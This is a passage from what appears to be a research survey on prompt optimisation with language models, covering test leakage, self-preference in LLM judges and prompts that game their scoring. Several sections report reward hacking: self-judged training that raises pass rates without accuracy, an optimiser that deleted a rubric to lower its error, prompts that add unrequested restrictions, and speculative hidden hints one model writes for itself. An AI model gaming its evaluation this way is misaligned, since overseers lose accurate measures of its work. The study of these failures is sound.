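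On IFBench, the new prompt led GPT-4.1 Mini to correct 12 answers it had previously got wrong and miss two it had previously got right, raising its score from 18 to 28 out of 42. If the prompt had made no difference, each change would have been equally likely to be a gain or a loss, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur only 1.3% of the time. Answers changed about as often as on Hearsay, but nearly all the changes were improvements.

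Some answers change even when the prompt doesn't. GPT-4o-mini ran one unchanged IFBench prompt twice on the 42 test questions, and one answer went from right to wrong. In another IFBench run with the same model, ten answers changed after the prompt was edited. On AIME, two runs of an identical seed prompt solved four and three of the 30 problems. Both re-runs used temperature 0, which is meant to minimise randomness. These results suggest that rewording caused most of the changes on IFBench, but neither re-run covers Hearsay. Repeated runs of the seed prompt on Hearsay would show how many of the 13 changes there came from noise.

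### How test information gets into the prompt

Test data influences the prompt most directly when the meta-model is shown its errors on the test. Mitra and Mahmud did this deliberately in a separate Hearsay experiment, using an earlier version of their optimiser with 30 training questions and 64 test questions. The seed prompt got 44 of the 64 test questions right. The final prompt got 47 right when GPT-5 hadn't seen the test questions, and 61 when GPT-5 had received them as feedback.

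| Condition | Correct before | Correct after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions hidden | 44/64 (68.8%) | 47/64 (73.4%) | 3 questions |
| Test questions used as feedback | 44/64 (68.8%) | 61/64 (95.3%) | 17 questions |

The extra 14 correct answers are far more than noise would normally produce. GPT-5 could have copied the answers, or it could have found better legal rules by studying more cases. A score for the exposed prompt on fresh questions would have distinguished these explanations, but Mitra and Mahmud don't report one. Either way, 95.3% is not an estimate of accuracy on new cases.

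People can also carry information from the test set into the optimisation. *Trace2Policy* (2026) describes a system that turns records of expert decisions into written rules and then refines them. According to Mitra and Mahmud, a human curator in its Hearsay experiment looked at errors on the held-out set during one round of refinement.

A team learns less about a test set from its scores than from its questions, but the information adds up with repeated checks. A team might try ten optimiser settings, test each winning prompt on the same 200 questions and report the highest score. If all ten prompts are equally good at 70% accuracy, and their scores have a correlation of 0.6, the reported score will be about 3 points too high on average. The team has used the test set for selection, even though the optimiser had no access to the questions.

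Even when the feedback and test questions are in separate files, some may be near-duplicates. Suppose 40 of 200 test questions are close copies of feedback questions, and the seed prompt scores 70% on both the copies and the rest. If a new rule leads the model to answer all the copies correctly but doesn't improve its score on the rest, the test score rises to 76%. Related questions within a set also make it less informative than its size suggests. If 50 questions come from ten documents and the task model gets either all or none of the questions about each document right, the set is only as informative as ten independent questions.

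Splitting by document, customer or conversation keeps each known group from appearing in both the optimisation data and the test set, but it can't remove quirks shared by the whole collection. *TextReg* (2026) notes that optimised prompts tend to accumulate narrow instructions and may keep working on held-out examples from the same source while failing on related tasks. A claim about wider use therefore needs a test set from another source.

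Researchers can also let test results influence their choice of method or analysis. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* reports two complete runs with Qwen3.8-27B on the same test questions. GEPA gained 4.8 points on MATH-500 in the first and 7.6 in the second. The researchers made the second run their main result because it finished without being resumed, recovered or moved to another server endpoint. That is a sensible reason, but they disclose that they chose it after seeing both sets of results and that the test questions were no longer fresh.

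Writing down the criteria in advance makes it harder to adjust such choices to fit the results. Marchenko and Somov did this for 18 predictions, of which only five held fully. They counted one prediction as a miss even though recalculating its threshold after the outcome would have made it a success.

All these leaks can occur even when the meta-model and task model are different, as they were in the RFDPO, GEPA and SkillOpt runs above. Li and Long found selection bias with no meta-model at all. A large gap between validation and test scores is therefore no evidence that using one model for both roles caused harm, and using separate models doesn't fix a contaminated test.

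### Searching the prompt for copied examples

If the same questions are used for feedback and for selecting prompts, a meta-model can raise validation scores by pasting those questions into the prompt, without finding a general rule. Li and Long showed an extreme case with GPT-5.2 on a small task with invented labels. As they added more labelled validation examples to the prompt, validation accuracy rose to 100% and accuracy on separate questions fell to zero.

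Mitra and Mahmud checked whether the returned prompts contained text copied verbatim from the training or test files. They converted the text to lower case, removed punctuation and searched the files for every sequence of eight consecutive words in each prompt. Sixteen of the 19 prompts had no match. The other three contained either a stock mathematical phrase, "the set of all finite subsets of R", or a pattern of true and false answer options, neither of which looks like a copied question.

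A check for shared eight-word sequences can miss a paraphrased test question. For example, a test question might ask whether a postcard from Leeds can prove that Ana was in Leeds, while the prompt contains a worked example about Ben and a letter from Hull. The two may pass the check, yet the example gives away the answer. RFDPO's instructions to GPT-5 forbid this kind of disguised copying, but Mitra and Mahmud acknowledge that the instructions are the only safeguard.

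Searches of training data also miss paraphrases. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, acknowledges this about its own scan for eight-token sequences. Training on paraphrased test questions can greatly inflate scores. *CleanScore* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which a 13-billion-parameter model matched far larger models after training on reworded or translated test questions.

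Finding paraphrased validation or test questions in the optimisation data requires comparing meaning. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026) reports two checks, one by an AI and one by humans, for generated examples that matched validation or test questions in substance. Neither check found any. In a self-referential setup, a different model should do the AI check, because the model that paraphrased a question may also fail to recognise the copy.

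### Hints that only one model understands

A model that writes and runs its own prompts could in principle leak examples in a form that neither check would detect. It might write a short phrase that cues a particular question and answer but that a person or another model could not interpret. Such a hint would be more likely to work when the same model writes and reads it, because both steps use the same learned associations.

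The experiments above contain no direct evidence of this. In some of the OPRO runs PaLM 2-L wrote prompts for itself, but the best of them on GSM8K, "Break this down.", is plain advice that refers to no particular question. Marchenko and Somov show that a prompt can depend on one task model without any such code. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote all their optimised prompts, and the search selected them by their scores on Gemma 3 12B. Four prompts significantly improved Gemma's results on the group that had started out worst, but none of these gains held on either of two other task models. So if a prompt works only on the model that wrote it, the reason may just be that it was selected by its scores on that model.

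A hint about one feedback question shouldn't help with unrelated test questions, so it shouldn't raise the score on an uncontaminated test. If a phrase in the prompt does help with new questions, the improvement is real for that model, even if nobody can explain it.

The exposure experiment could test for hidden hints if two models, A and B, each wrote prompts from the same set of questions and answers. Both models would then run all the prompts on those exposed questions and on fresh ones. For each combination of model and prompt writer, the evaluator would subtract the gain on fresh questions from the gain on exposed ones to find the benefit of exposure. Suppose A's prompts give a benefit of 20 points when A runs them and 9 when B does, while B's prompts give 18 points when B runs them and 10 when A does. The pairing contrast is then 20 + 18 − 9 − 10 = 19 points, and each model benefits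 much more from leaked information that it wrote down itself.

Private hints could produce such a result, but so could a familiar style of explanation. To distinguish between them, the evaluator could have a third model restate each prompt in plain words, keeping every rule and example. If the extra benefit disappears while the gain on fresh questions stays the same, the extra benefit probably depended on the exact wording.

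## Choosing who scores the candidates: self-preference in the judge

Scoring against an answer key avoids self-preference because the same answer gets the same mark no matter which model wrote it. Even open-ended tasks often have parts that code can check, such as a word limit or whether a program passes its tests. For everything else the experimenter has to choose a judge, which can be a separate model or the task model itself.

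Using the same model as the judge is convenient, but it risks self-preference, a judge's tendency to score its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. A separate judge has no outputs of its own in the search, but it still has other biases and may be worse at telling good answers from bad ones.

### Two searches without an answer key

In SPO, the label-free loop from Xiang and colleagues introduced earlier, the meta-model reads the best prompt's answers to three questions and revises the prompt without being told which answers were wrong. The only check on the revision is the judge's comparison of the old and new answers, shown in shuffled order.

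A revision becomes the new best prompt only if the judge prefers its answers, so any consistent bias in the judge determines which prompts are kept. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that shuffling the answers can't remove all of the judge's biases. But they understate the judge's role when they argue that a verdict only serves as a reference for the next round, and that these biases therefore don't affect the overall trend.

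They also swapped the judge on the BBH-Navigate task. An answer key produced the final scores, so no judge could inflate them.

| Task model | Judge: GPT-4o-mini | Judge: Llama 3 70B | Judge: Claude-3.5-Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.8 | 94.5 | 95.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.7 | 94.2 | 86.8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 82.0 | 82.0 | 68.2 |

*Scores on BBH-Navigate after SPO, by judge. The GPT-4o-mini column is the one whose meta-model the paper labels inconsistently.*

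GPT-4o-mini and Llama each did best when they judged themselves. The pairing contrast, with judges in place of prompt writers, is 97.8 + 94.2 − 94.5 − 90.7 = +6.8 points. It rises to 10.2 if the GPT-4o-mini column should have held the scores that another table gives for Claude-3.5-Sonnet as the meta-model. Self-judging did no visible harm and may have helped, but this is one task, and a search based on three questions depends a lot on luck. Claude-3.5-Sonnet, the strongest of the three judges, picked the worst prompts for two of the three task models.

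*LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) presents PDO, a method that runs the search for a prompt as a tournament. PDO starts with 20 to 50 prompts and counts how often each beats each of the others in the judge's comparisons. Before a duel, it draws a plausible win probability for each pair from a Beta distribution based on the wins so far. If a prompt has won 6 of 10 duels against a rival, the draws center around 58% with a standard deviation of 14 points, so they quite often fall below 50%. After 60 wins in 100, the standard deviation is only 5 points. PDO uses the draws to pick a strong prompt and an opponent that might still beat it, which avoids unnecessary comparisons between prompts unlikely to win. It occasionally adds rewrites of the leading prompts. The winner is the prompt that beats the most rivals in more than half of their duels.

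Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, wrote the prompts, judged the duels and did the final evaluation, and it seems to have been the task model too. On multiple-choice tasks, the judge was given each answer with its reasoning, but not the answer key. If two prompts led to different answers, the judge had to work out which was right. Otherwise, it chose the better reasoning.

PDO beat the other label-free methods on 13 of 16 reasoning tasks. One exception was Geometric, where the model identifies shapes from drawing commands and PDO scored 59.8% to SPO's 65.0%. Wu and colleagues traced the problem to the judge. When two prompts gave different answers on Geometric, the Llama judge picked the right one only 59% of the time, barely better than chance, compared with 89% on an object-tracking task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 87% of the time on Geometric, and with Claude as the judge,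 PDO overtook SPO.

On Geometric, Llama couldn't identify the right answer, perhaps because it shared the task model's errors. It wasn't favouring one author, since both answers came from the same task model. Before worrying about self-preference, an experimenter should label about a hundred pairs of differing answers and check how often the judge picks the right one.

### When a bonus for the author cancels

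Suppose a judge's score for an output is the sum of three parts:

$$J = q + b + t$$

Here $q$ is the output's real quality, $b$ is a fixed bonus the judge gives its own outputs, and $t$ is a bonus for a style familiar to the judge. Model A judges the following invented comparisons.

| Comparison | Output | Quality $q$ | Author bonus $b$ | Style bonus $t$ | Score $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two prompts, same style | A under prompt 1 | 7.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 8.0 |
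| | A under prompt 2 | 7.4 | 1.0 | 0 | **8.4** |
| Two prompts, different styles | A under prompt 1 | 7.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | **8.6** |
| | A under prompt 2 | 7.4 | 1.0 | 0 | 8.4 |
| Two models | A under prompt 2 | 7.4 | 1.0 | 0 | **8.4** |
| | B under its own prompt | 7.9 | 0 | 0 | 7.9 |

*Bold marks the judge's choice.*

When A compares two prompts by scoring the answers it writes with each, both scores include the author bonus A gives its own work. The bonus cancels, and prompt 2, the better prompt, wins. A style bonus cancels only if both prompts produce the same style. If prompt 1 leads to answers in a format that A scores higher, A picks prompt 1, and the meta-model bases its next revisions on the worse prompt. When A compares its own answer with model B's, only A's answer gets the author bonus, so B's better answer loses.

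Most studies of self-preference test whether a judge favours its own answers over those of other models. This bias largely cancels out in a prompt search, but it applies in full if the same judge then ranks the optimised model against other models.

The bonus also has to be constant to cancel, and with yes-or-no criteria it isn't. Suppose a judge wrongly passes half of its own failing answers but never fails a good one. If the true pass rates under two prompts are 60% and 70%, the judge reports 80% and 85%. The better prompt still leads, but by 5 points instead of 10, and detecting that difference as reliably takes about two and a half times as many examples.

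Using a separate judge doesn't get rid of the style bonus, because the search will drift towards the style that judge scores highly. Unrelated judges can re-score the same stored outputs to check for this drift. Wu and colleagues did this on a set of open-ended questions. Llama had guided the search and also given the final scores, from 1 to 5, by comparing outputs with reference answers. It scored PDO's prompts 0.18 points higher than SPO's. Four judges from other developers scored them 0.09 to 0.20 points higher, with an average of 0.15.

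PDO's lead is therefore not just a result of bias in Llama's scoring. But SPO also lets a judge choose its prompts, so both sets of outputs may have drifted the same way, which comparing them can't reveal. It would have helped to re-score the seed prompt's outputs too. If the gain over the seed was larger in Llama's scores than in the other judges' scores, the difference would estimate how far the search had favoured outputs that Llama rates highly. Ten human raters did agree with the direction of Llama's scores 87% of the time, on 20 examples.

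In the SPO experiments on writing, role-play and humanities questions, GPT-4o compared answers from GPT-4o-mini, Claude-3.5-Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 after prompt optimisation. Xiang and colleagues report that smaller models such as GPT-4o-mini, with optimised prompts, often beat larger ones. Some of those wins may reflect family preference, because GPT-4o is closely related to GPT-4o-mini. Comparing GPT-4o-mini with itself before and after optimisation is safer, because the same model wrote both sets of answers.

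### Telling self-preference from real quality

A judge that usually picks its own answers may be the model that writes the best ones. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this with the DBG score, the difference between the biased and gold judges. It takes how often a judge prefers its own answers and subtracts how often a "gold" panel of three strong models, unrelated to those under test, prefers them. Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers 52.3% of the time and the gold panel preferred them 54.5% of the time, so Qwen underrated itself by 2.2 points. A comparison with Llama-3.1-70B alone, which preferred Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time, would have made Qwen look slightly biased towards itself.

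In their model, the chance that a judge prefers its own answer depends on the quality gap $\delta$ and the bias $b$ through the logistic function $g(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$:

$$\text{DBG} = \mathbb{E}\big[g(\delta + b) - g(\delta)\big]$$

The same bias gives different DBG scores against different opponents. With $b = 0.4$ and answers of equal quality, the score is 10 points. Against a much weaker opponent ($\delta = 3$), it is 1.5 points, because the judge would have preferred its own answer nearly every time even without the bias. DBG scores are therefore best compared between judges facing similarly matched opponents. The gold panel is also fallible, and agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 comparisons.

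A judge that can't tell which answer is better will pick its own about half the time. If its answers are nearly always worse, this guessing looks like strong self-preference. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore replaced the judge's own inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model. If a judge votes for its own wrong answer 40% of the time and for another model's wrong answer to the same question 35% of the time, only the 5-point difference counts as self-preference.

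Across reproductions of four earlier studies, this control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured bias, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. It also reversed a conclusion about model size. Chen and colleagues had found that small models are the most biased, with a DBG score of 41.7 for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 2.1 for the 14-billion version. Using AlpacaEval's everyday instructions, Roytburg and colleagues found that the smallest Qwen voted for its own inferior answers 49.8% of the time, but it had been guessing, because it voted for other models' inferior answers just as often. The 14-billion and 32-billion versions did prefer their own answers, voting for their own inferior ones 9.2 and 11.9 points more often than for other models' inferior ones.

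Crossed panels, in which every judge scores every contestant, don't need a gold standard. In *Who Judges Matters* by Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families compared answers from all four. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 62.0% support and the other families' answers 46.0% on average, which suggests a 16-point bias. The Yi judge gave Yi answers 49.7% and the others 50.1%, which suggests no such bias.

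But Qwen's answers were the best of the four and Yi's the worst, so a fair comparison holds the answers fixed and changes the judge. The other three judges gave Qwen's answers 54.4% and Yi's 42.1%, and each family's own judge scored its answers 7.6 points higher. The average increase across the four families was 6.7 points, and it changed little when Awuni and colleagues controlled for length, estimated quality and the opinions of human annotators.

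Position was a larger problem. Swapping the order of two answers changed the judges' verdicts 55.4% of the time, and Gemma's 78.8% of the time. A judge with a stable preference and only random errors can't change its verdict more than 50% of the time, so Gemma was mostly choosing by position. An optimiser that shows the judge each pair in only one order would select prompts largely by where their answers appeared.

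### Why the studies disagree

A judge may favor its own answers even when the criteria are objective. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this using instructions and programs that code can check. They measured how often a judge wrongly passed a criterion that an answer had failed, and divided the rate for its own answers by the rate for unrelated models' answers. On IFEval, a set of instructions such as "use no commas", 11 of 12 judges had a ratio above 1, though most of the intervals included 1.

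On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, GPT-5's ratio was 20. However, its verdicts were right 97% of the time, and a ratio can get very large when the errors in the denominator are rare. GPT-5 could also get a high ratio without preferring its own work. If it misunderstands a problem when writing the program, it may misunderstand it again when judging whether the program passes a test.

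The same study found less self-preference when judges checked each answer separately against criteria than when they chose between two answers. But Wu and colleagues found that direct comparisons picked better prompts than separate scores in seven of eight tests. These results are compatible because the same model writes both answers in a prompt search. Direct comparison is therefore a good choice there, but a worse one for ranking different models.

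The largest recent estimate comes from medicine. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers, shown in random order without the models' names. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models did (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26). All eight models favoured their own answers, by amounts ranging from 0.32 positions for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Removing the scoring criteria made little difference.

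Doctors have not finished checking the answers, so any one model may have been right to rank its own answer higher than the other models did. But they can't all have been right, because the places of eight answers must average 4.5, and the win rates in the study imply that the models placed their own answers at 3.43 on average. Whatever the correct ranking is, they overrated themselves by an average of 1.07 places. This could be because each model favors its own style, or because a model that favors a certain treatment will recommend it when writing an answer and approve of it when judging.

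Writing style is the obvious possible cause of self-preference, and *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested judges without it. Ten models each picked 20 story elements from a shared list of 200 ready-made sentences, then rated one another's selections on a seven-point scale. The models wrote no prose, so none could favour its own phrasing. Their choices still differed enough for a simple classifier to identify the model half the time, against 10% by chance.

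In blind rating, self-preference was 0.003 points (interval −0.05 to 0.06) after controlling for selection quality and judge severity. This estimate excludes two of the ten judges, which gave nearly everything the same marks. Including them raised it to 0.18, but self-preference across all ten was not significant in a statistical model that let the effect vary by judge. The judges varied widely, so some may still favor their own output even though the average is near zero.

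Chae and colleagues then labeled the selections, sometimes falsely. Labeling a selection "your own selection" rather than the work of "another language model" raised its score by 0.43 points, regardless of its actual source. In a repeat with research proposals, the self label raised the overall score but lowered the feasibility score.

The medical study also tried labels, which slightly reduced the bias, by 0.09 positions. Ansari and colleagues showed the name of every model, and a judge may not connect a name such as "GPT-5.6 Terra" with itself, whereas Chae and colleagues told the judge which work was its own. An optimisation loop should therefore not tell the judge that it wrote one of the answers, but hiding the names won't remove a preference for familiar text.

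Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, asked whether models resist corrections to their own work. A model wrote a draft that broke an instruction, and the official IFEval checker confirmed that a small edit fixed it. The model then accepted or rejected the edit within the same conversation, and a different model made the same decision in a new conversation. Models that had written the draft rejected 15.3% of the good edits, while models that had not written it rejected 20.4%. The difference was −5.1 points, with an interval from −12.9 to +2.7.

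This is a weak test of whether authors are fairer than outsiders, because the outsiders differed so much in strictness. Outsiders that reviewed drafts by GPT-4o-mini rejected 8.8% of the edits, while those that reviewed drafts by Llama rejected 43.6%. The researchers say that with 85 drafts they can't rule out effects smaller than about 13 points.

Differences in what the judges compared explain most of the disagreement between the three studies. In the medical study, the judge compared whole answers by different authors, so a preference for its own style or opinions could fully affect the scores. In the story task, all the sentences came from the same list. In the revision study, the drafts with and without the edit were almost entirely the author's own text, so any bonus for that author should nearly cancel, just as it does between two prompts for one task model. The cancellation argument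 therefore predicts a null result there, and we can infer little from it about rankings of different models.

Two other findings support this reading. Chen and colleagues had a third model rewrite both sides' answers in a common, "attractive" style, and the DBG score of the untuned Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable each answer was to the judge, and found that judges gave the words of their own family's answers roughly twice the probability on average. Adding this measure to their statistical model cut the estimated family effect by 61%. This correlation doesn't establish that predictability causes the preference, since a good answer might be both easier to predict and more deserving.

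The studies also used different models. The medical judges were recent and mostly strong, while the revision study deliberately used weaker ones that still fail to follow simple instructions. Nobody has run all the designs on one set of judges, so model differences could still explain part of the gap.

### A judge from the same family

The medical study suggests that switching to another model from the same developer does little to make the judge more independent. Ansari and colleagues report that judges placed their own family's two answers an average of 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. They caution that this average includes judges ranking their own answers, so it doesn't isolate how judges treat the other model in their family.

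The two published averages are enough to roughly separate a model's bias toward its own answers from its bias toward its sibling's. Let $a$ be how much higher an answer scores when its author judges it, and $s$ how much higher it scores when the author's sibling does, both relative to the six judges from other families. If the family figure is a plain average over the two related judges, then $(a+s)/2 = 1.27$. The 1.22 figure compares the author with all seven other judges, including the sibling, so $a - s/7 = 1.22$. Solving gives $a \approx 1.39$ and $s \approx 1.16$. On these estimates, replacing the author with its sibling as judge would remove only about a sixth of the bias.

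The pattern may extend to models that handle images. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports a positive preference in nine of 12 pairings between different models built on Qwen. Twelve fair coin flips would give at least nine heads about 7% of the time, so this result is only suggestive.

A panel of judges from several model families is better than a single judge. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five judges, one per family, was at least as accurate as its individual members and less biased, though some bias remained. For a final comparison of two models, it makes sense to leave both models' families out of the panel. If that isn't possible, the evaluator should report each judge's verdict separately. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with many subjective criteria, the choice of judge could shift a model's score by up to 10 points.

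### From training data to prompts

A judge can also favour another model that was trained on the judge's outputs. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, trained copies of a small model on 30,000 answers written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3. The three large models then judged the copies against each other.

The leakage score is the percentage by which a copy's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under both teachers. If each copy wins 60% of the time when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does, the average is 50% and the score is 20%. For copies of Mistral-7B trained by GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6%. It fell to 8.9% when the judges were models closely related to the teachers, and to 2.8% when they were more distantly related. The score was about zero for GPT-4o paired with Llama, so leakage doesn't always occur.

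The judges did no better than chance at recognising their own students' answers, while a small trained classifier identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. So the teachers left a detectable mark on the text, and a judge could favour answers with that mark without recognising where they came from.

In one comparison, Li and colleagues varied how the small model learned from its teacher. This is especially relevant here because optimising a prompt changes no weights.

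| How the teacher influenced the model | Weights changed? | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the teacher's answers | yes | 23.6% |
| Training on the teacher's choices between pairs of answers | yes | 5.2% |
| Four of the teacher's answers shown in the prompt | no | −2.7% |

The leakage vanished when the teacher's answers appeared only in the prompt, so the 23.6% figure shouldn't be applied to a study in which a model only writes prompts and later judges their results.

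The −2.7% doesn't guarantee safety either. The four examples were a random sample, not selected for a judge's scores. A label-free search tries many prompts and keeps the ones its judge scores highest, so it is much more likely to find a style the judge favors. A prompt can also ask directly for the style and formatting the judge favors, such as a certain tone, headings or short paragraphs, and a capable task model will comply. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the students' answers, removing the teachers' style cut the leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing the formatting cut it to 9.8%.

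The direct test would use two meta-models, A and B, and a task model C from a third family. A and B each write prompts for C. In one arm, the winning prompts are those that score best against an answer key, and in the other, each meta-model judges its own prompts. C then answers new questions using every winning prompt, and A and B both score every answer.

Suppose that in the arm with the answer key, A scores the answers from its own prompt 7.5 and those from B's prompt 7.3, while B scores the same two sets 7.2 and 7.1. A's prompt leads by 0.2 with one judge and 0.1 with the other, so there is hardly any leakage. In the arm with self-judging, A scores the answers from its own prompt 8.2 and those from B's prompt 7.4, while B scores them 7.3 and 7.9. Each judge now scores the answers from its own prompt higher, A by 0.8 and B by 0.6. Because C wrote every answer, the change can't come from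 judges favoring their own writing. The most likely cause is that each search adapted its prompt to what its own judge scores highly.

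## Inspecting the winning prompt for gaming

A prompt search keeps whatever scores highest, so it favors prompts that exploit mistakes in the scoring rule as readily as prompts that produce better answers. Prompt gaming occurs when a prompt raises the measured score without improving performance on the task. Held-out questions remove the inflation that comes from luck, but they don't reveal gaming if the same flawed rule scores them.

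*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a prompt search that improved its score by removing the rubric. The task model rated code from 1 to 5, and a meta-model rewrote its instructions to bring the ratings closer to reference scores. One rewrite replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder, so the task model returned prose with no ratings, and the scoring program filled each gap with a 3. The original ratings had mostly been too high, so a constant 3 was closer to the references. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the program promoted the empty prompt. The program had compared ratings with reference scores throughout, so using reference scores doesn't rule out gaming either.

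### When the rewriter and the judge share an idea of a good answer

When a judge is part of the process, an instruction that games the evaluation stays in the prompt only if the meta-model writes it and the judge lets it through. This is more likely when the two share a blind spot. For example, a meta-model that treats a confident tone as a sign of expertise might add "never express doubt" to the prompt, and a judge with the same weights might reward the resulting answers.

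Pan, He and colleagues (2024) proposed this explanation in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, after an experiment in which one model edited 23 college application essays over five rounds and scored each version. Human annotators applied the same rubric. GPT-3.5's scores for its own edits rose well above the human ratings, which fell in the last round. The model's scores and the human ratings both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. GPT-4 also scored its edits too high, but the human ratings of its later essays improved.

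Shared weights can't fully explain the gap between the model's scores and the human ones. When GPT-3.5 scored the same essays one at a time, without the editing history, its scores stayed close to the human scores. The gap was clear only when the author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds. Most prompt optimisers give each role a fresh request, which is closer to scoring without the history. Pan and colleagues never used different models for author and judge, so they couldn't measure how much sharing one model added to the gap.

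Newer experiments find similar gaps, though they mostly train the model's weights instead of repeating the essay task. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had Qwen3-4B answer GSM8K maths problems, judge its own answers without a key, and train on those verdicts. Its pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. Zhou had deliberately lowered the accuracy by suppressing written reasoning. For a judge of correctness, the gap between pass rate and accuracy is

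$$\text{gap} = (1-a)F - aM$$

where $a$ is accuracy, $F$ is the share of wrong answers that the judge passes and $M$ is the share of right answers that it fails. The gap can't exceed $1-a$, so this kind of gaming has little room on tasks that the model mostly gets right. When the models could reason and were right at least three quarters of the time, the gap was 9 to 13 points.

Zhou then gave the answers to other judges.

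| Judge | Wrong answers passed before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama all pass it | 43.8% | 55.2% |

The rate rose by 25 points for the model that had guided the training, and by 15 and 9 points for the two unrelated judges. Using the same model to guide training and to judge may have made the problem worse, although Gemma's rate had less room to rise. But many of the errors also fooled the unrelated judges. Zhou found a similar gap without any training, by picking the answer that the judge rated highest out of several, which is closer to what a prompt search does.

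Requiring the judge to commit to its own answer before using the one under review cut the share of wrong answers it passed from 71.9% to 1.2%. This helped far more than changing the judge. The method works for questions with one right answer that the judge can usually find, as it could here, but not for essays.

Giving the evaluator a few true answers can also help. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a self-judged training run in which accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. Supplying true answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. Nobody seems to have tried the equivalent in an otherwise label-free prompt search, but it would require little labeling.

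### Counting gamed prompts

In *PrefPO*, Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026) tried to count how often optimisers produce gamed prompts. Their own optimiser, also called PrefPO, needs only a starting prompt and written criteria. In the main experiments, GPT-4o was the task model and GPT-5 was both judge and meta-model. When the search started from only one prompt, GPT-4.1 wrote a second.

In each round, GPT-4o answers under two prompts. GPT-5 judges the outputs against the criteria, without seeing the prompts, and explains its preference. It then rewrites the losing prompt with the whole comparison still in its context, and the new version joins the pool.

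Singhal and colleagues judged the resulting prompts on hygiene and hacking. Prompt hygiene is how easily people can read and maintain a prompt. They measured it by length, repetition and similarity to the original, and by ratings for readability, specification quality and maintainability. Prompt hacking is their term for adding restrictions that the criteria don't contain, to make a pass more likely. They used IFEval-Hard, a set of 148 instruction prompts on which GPT-4o had failed at least once in 20 tries. TextGrad, a rival optimiser that also used GPT-5, turned a request for at least 50 sentences into one for exactly 65. For a poem that had to end with a specified question, its prompt grew to 4,002 characters and banned apostrophes, contractions and accented letters throughout.

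| Prompts | Flagged as hacked | Passed all 20 runs | Length relative to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.8% | – | 1 |
| TextGrad | 85.8% | 84.5% | 14.7 |
| PrefPO | 37.2% | 82.4% | 4.7 |
| PrefPO told to make minimal changes | 31% | 75.7% | 2.2 |

*Results on IFEval-Hard. The lengths are averages over all the prompts in each search.*

The difference between 127 flagged prompts and 55 is far too large to be noise, but its meaning depends on how reliable the judge was. GPT-4.1 flagged the prompts by majority vote over three runs. Its votes were unanimous for 83% of TextGrad's prompts and 91% of PrefPO's, which shows that it was consistent but not that it was accurate. In the human check, which covered only hygiene, sixteen colleagues rated prompts for ten of the tasks and agreed poorly with one another. GPT-4.1 had also written the first variant in each PrefPO search, so it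 was not entirely independent of the prompts it inspected.

Singhal and colleagues compared their own method with a competitor, using a definition and a judge they had chosen. According to a blog post by their company, Distyl AI, they also tuned the judge to detect hacking. This doesn't make the result wrong, and they warn that the absolute rates should be treated with caution because the judge flagged 19 of the untouched prompts.

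The definition also covers more than prompt gaming. If a model counts words badly, a target of 200 words is a sensible way to stay under 300, and the user still gets what they asked for. Banning apostrophes from a poem is worse, because it may harm the poem in a way the automatic checks can't detect. Singhal and colleagues argue that such restrictions degrade the answers, but their scores don't measure that. Having people compare the answers would separate harmless safety margins from gaming.

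A side experiment tests whether sharing one model between judge and rewriter matters. GPT-4o remained the task model, and code did the final scoring.

| Judge | GPT-4o rewrites | GPT-5 rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.2% | 79.7% |
| GPT-5 | 74.3% | 83.8% |

The pairing contrast is 68.2 + 83.8 − 79.7 − 74.3 = −2.0 points, or three prompts out of 148. This is well within noise, so there is no sign that using the same model as judge and rewriter helped or hurt. Hacking rates for the four combinations would have been a better test, but they aren't given.

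### Exploits in plain words

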